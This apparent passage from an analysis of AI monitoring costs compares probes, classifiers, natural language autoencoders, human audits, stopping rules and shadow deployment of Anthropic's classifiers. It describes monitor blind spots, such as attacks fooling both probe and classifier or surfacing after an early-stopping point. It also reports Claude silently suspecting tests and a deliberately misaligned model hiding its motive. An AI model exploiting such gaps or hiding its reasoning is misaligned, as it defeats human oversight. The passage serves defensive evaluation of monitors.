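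Even at 5%, the method is expensive. A 2,000-token exchange needs 100 descriptions, or 13,000 generated tokens, which is 6.5 times the length of the exchange. The model that writes the descriptions is as large as the one under study. If every token costs the same, describing 5% of tokens therefore costs 6.5 times as much as the exchange itself. The following table adds this to the earlier example, with human reviews at $5:

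| Check | Share of a million daily exchanges | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | $10 |
| Second-stage classifier | 5.5% | $138 |
| One layer's activations, stored for a month | 100% | $440 |
| Human review of flagged exchanges | 0.05% | $2,500 |
| Human audit of random exchanges | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| Text descriptions of 5% of tokens | 100% | $65,000 |
| Text descriptions of 5% of tokens | 5.5% | $3,575 |
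| Text descriptions of 5% of tokens | 0.05% | $33 |

In this example, running the model for users costs $10,000 a day. Spending $65,000 to monitor it would be too expensive, but $33 for the flagged exchanges is trivial. This method is practical only with sampling, which would save just a few dollars if applied to the probe.

Interventions also multiply the computation needed to run a model. Munigety found the main components behind GPT-2 small's choice of names with about seven minutes of computation on an ordinary processor. A model with 27 billion parameters has over 200 times as many, so the same number of runs would take over 200 times as much computation, and there would be more components to test. Each activation-patching test takes three runs, so testing every exchange even once would take about three times as much computation as serving it. Stopping early, as Asiaee's betting method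 does, can save a large share of this computation.

Early stopping helps human audits most when something is badly wrong. Bounding a harm rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews, which cost $150,000 at $5 each, with or without a stopping rule. But suppose the true rate is 1%. A gambler who bets on 1% against 1 in 10,000 multiplies the money by 100 at each harmful exchange and loses about 1% of it at each clean one. One harmful exchange among the first 162 is enough to turn $1 into $20, and the chance of finding at least one is 80%. The auditors would then have strong evidence of a serious problem for about $800, and they could act on it weeks sooner.

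### Do probes make sampling unnecessary?

For the harms it targets, a probe that reads every token for 0.1% of inference cost leaves no gaps for an attacker to use, and nobody has to predict when harm will appear. A small external classifier can catch some of the probe's mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did and worked better together, even though the probe added almost no computation.

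The objection to relying on probes is that a probe tests only for what somebody thought of, and can miss most cases of that when its false alarm rate is kept low. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in text, have revealed things that no probe had been built to detect. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of cases had descriptions with signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. On real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1%. In an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators who had the descriptions found its hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for investigators with other tools.

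Those results are useful, but a success rate of 12–15% is far too low for a monitor. The descriptions can also be false, which is another reason to use them for investigation instead of automatic alarms. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved the method on long transcripts, but found that long training can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

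Readings that take more resources aren't always more informative, either. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* tested whether a monitoring model's activations contained knowledge of cheating that the monitor hadn't reported. Reading the monitor's written reasoning was more useful than translating its activations, and much easier. The two methods sometimes gave different results, so using both may still help.

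The sensible approach is to run probes on every exchange and use the expensive methods only on flagged exchanges and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because most harm that no probe was built to detect will be in unflagged exchanges.

### What a month of shadow deployment leaves out

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire don't report using an anytime-valid stopping rule in any of these systems. Anthropic's classifiers check an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and a single flag blocks the rest. In their tests, the researchers set the thresholds by how often the classifiers flagged ordinary conversations at any point, so the false alarm rate already accounts for the repeated checks. The probe doesn't clear an answer as safe before the model finishes writing it. Kramár and colleagues didn't study whether their methods could flag an answer partway through.

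The December 2025 trial of Constitutional Classifiers++ was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic but doesn't act on the results. This works very well for measuring costs, escalation and false alarms. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so at most 0.05% of traffic can have triggered false alarms.

The flag rate does not show how much harm the system misses. Out of a million exchanges, the system would flag 500 and the probe would clear about 945,000 without a second check. The flag rate would be the same whether those 945,000 contained ten harmful exchanges or a thousand. Running the second-stage classifier on a random 1% of them would add only about 0.24% to inference cost and would reveal some of the probe's misses, but not attacks that fool both the probe and the classifier. Users also see no refusals in a shadow deployment, so attackers have no reason to change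 their methods.

A shadow deployment would be a good test of a stopping rule because the monitor still processes every exchange to the end. Operators could record where the rule would have stopped and count how many of the monitor's flags would have been lost. This requires no labels, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks the rule would have missed, because most flags may be false alarms. A rule that lost only 2% of flags could still miss most of the real attacks that the full monitor catches, if attackers tend to reveal themselves late in an exchange.

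To check for missed harm, Anthropic had people try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testing of the previous generation had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The newer system's rate per attempt is almost four times lower, but one vulnerability is very little data. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the newer one would have done at least this well about 15% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, though, because testers build on what they have already tried.

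These tests also apply only to a system that reads every exchange to the end. If Anthropic added a rule for clearing exchanges early, it would have to repeat the red-teaming with testers who knew where the monitor stops reading.
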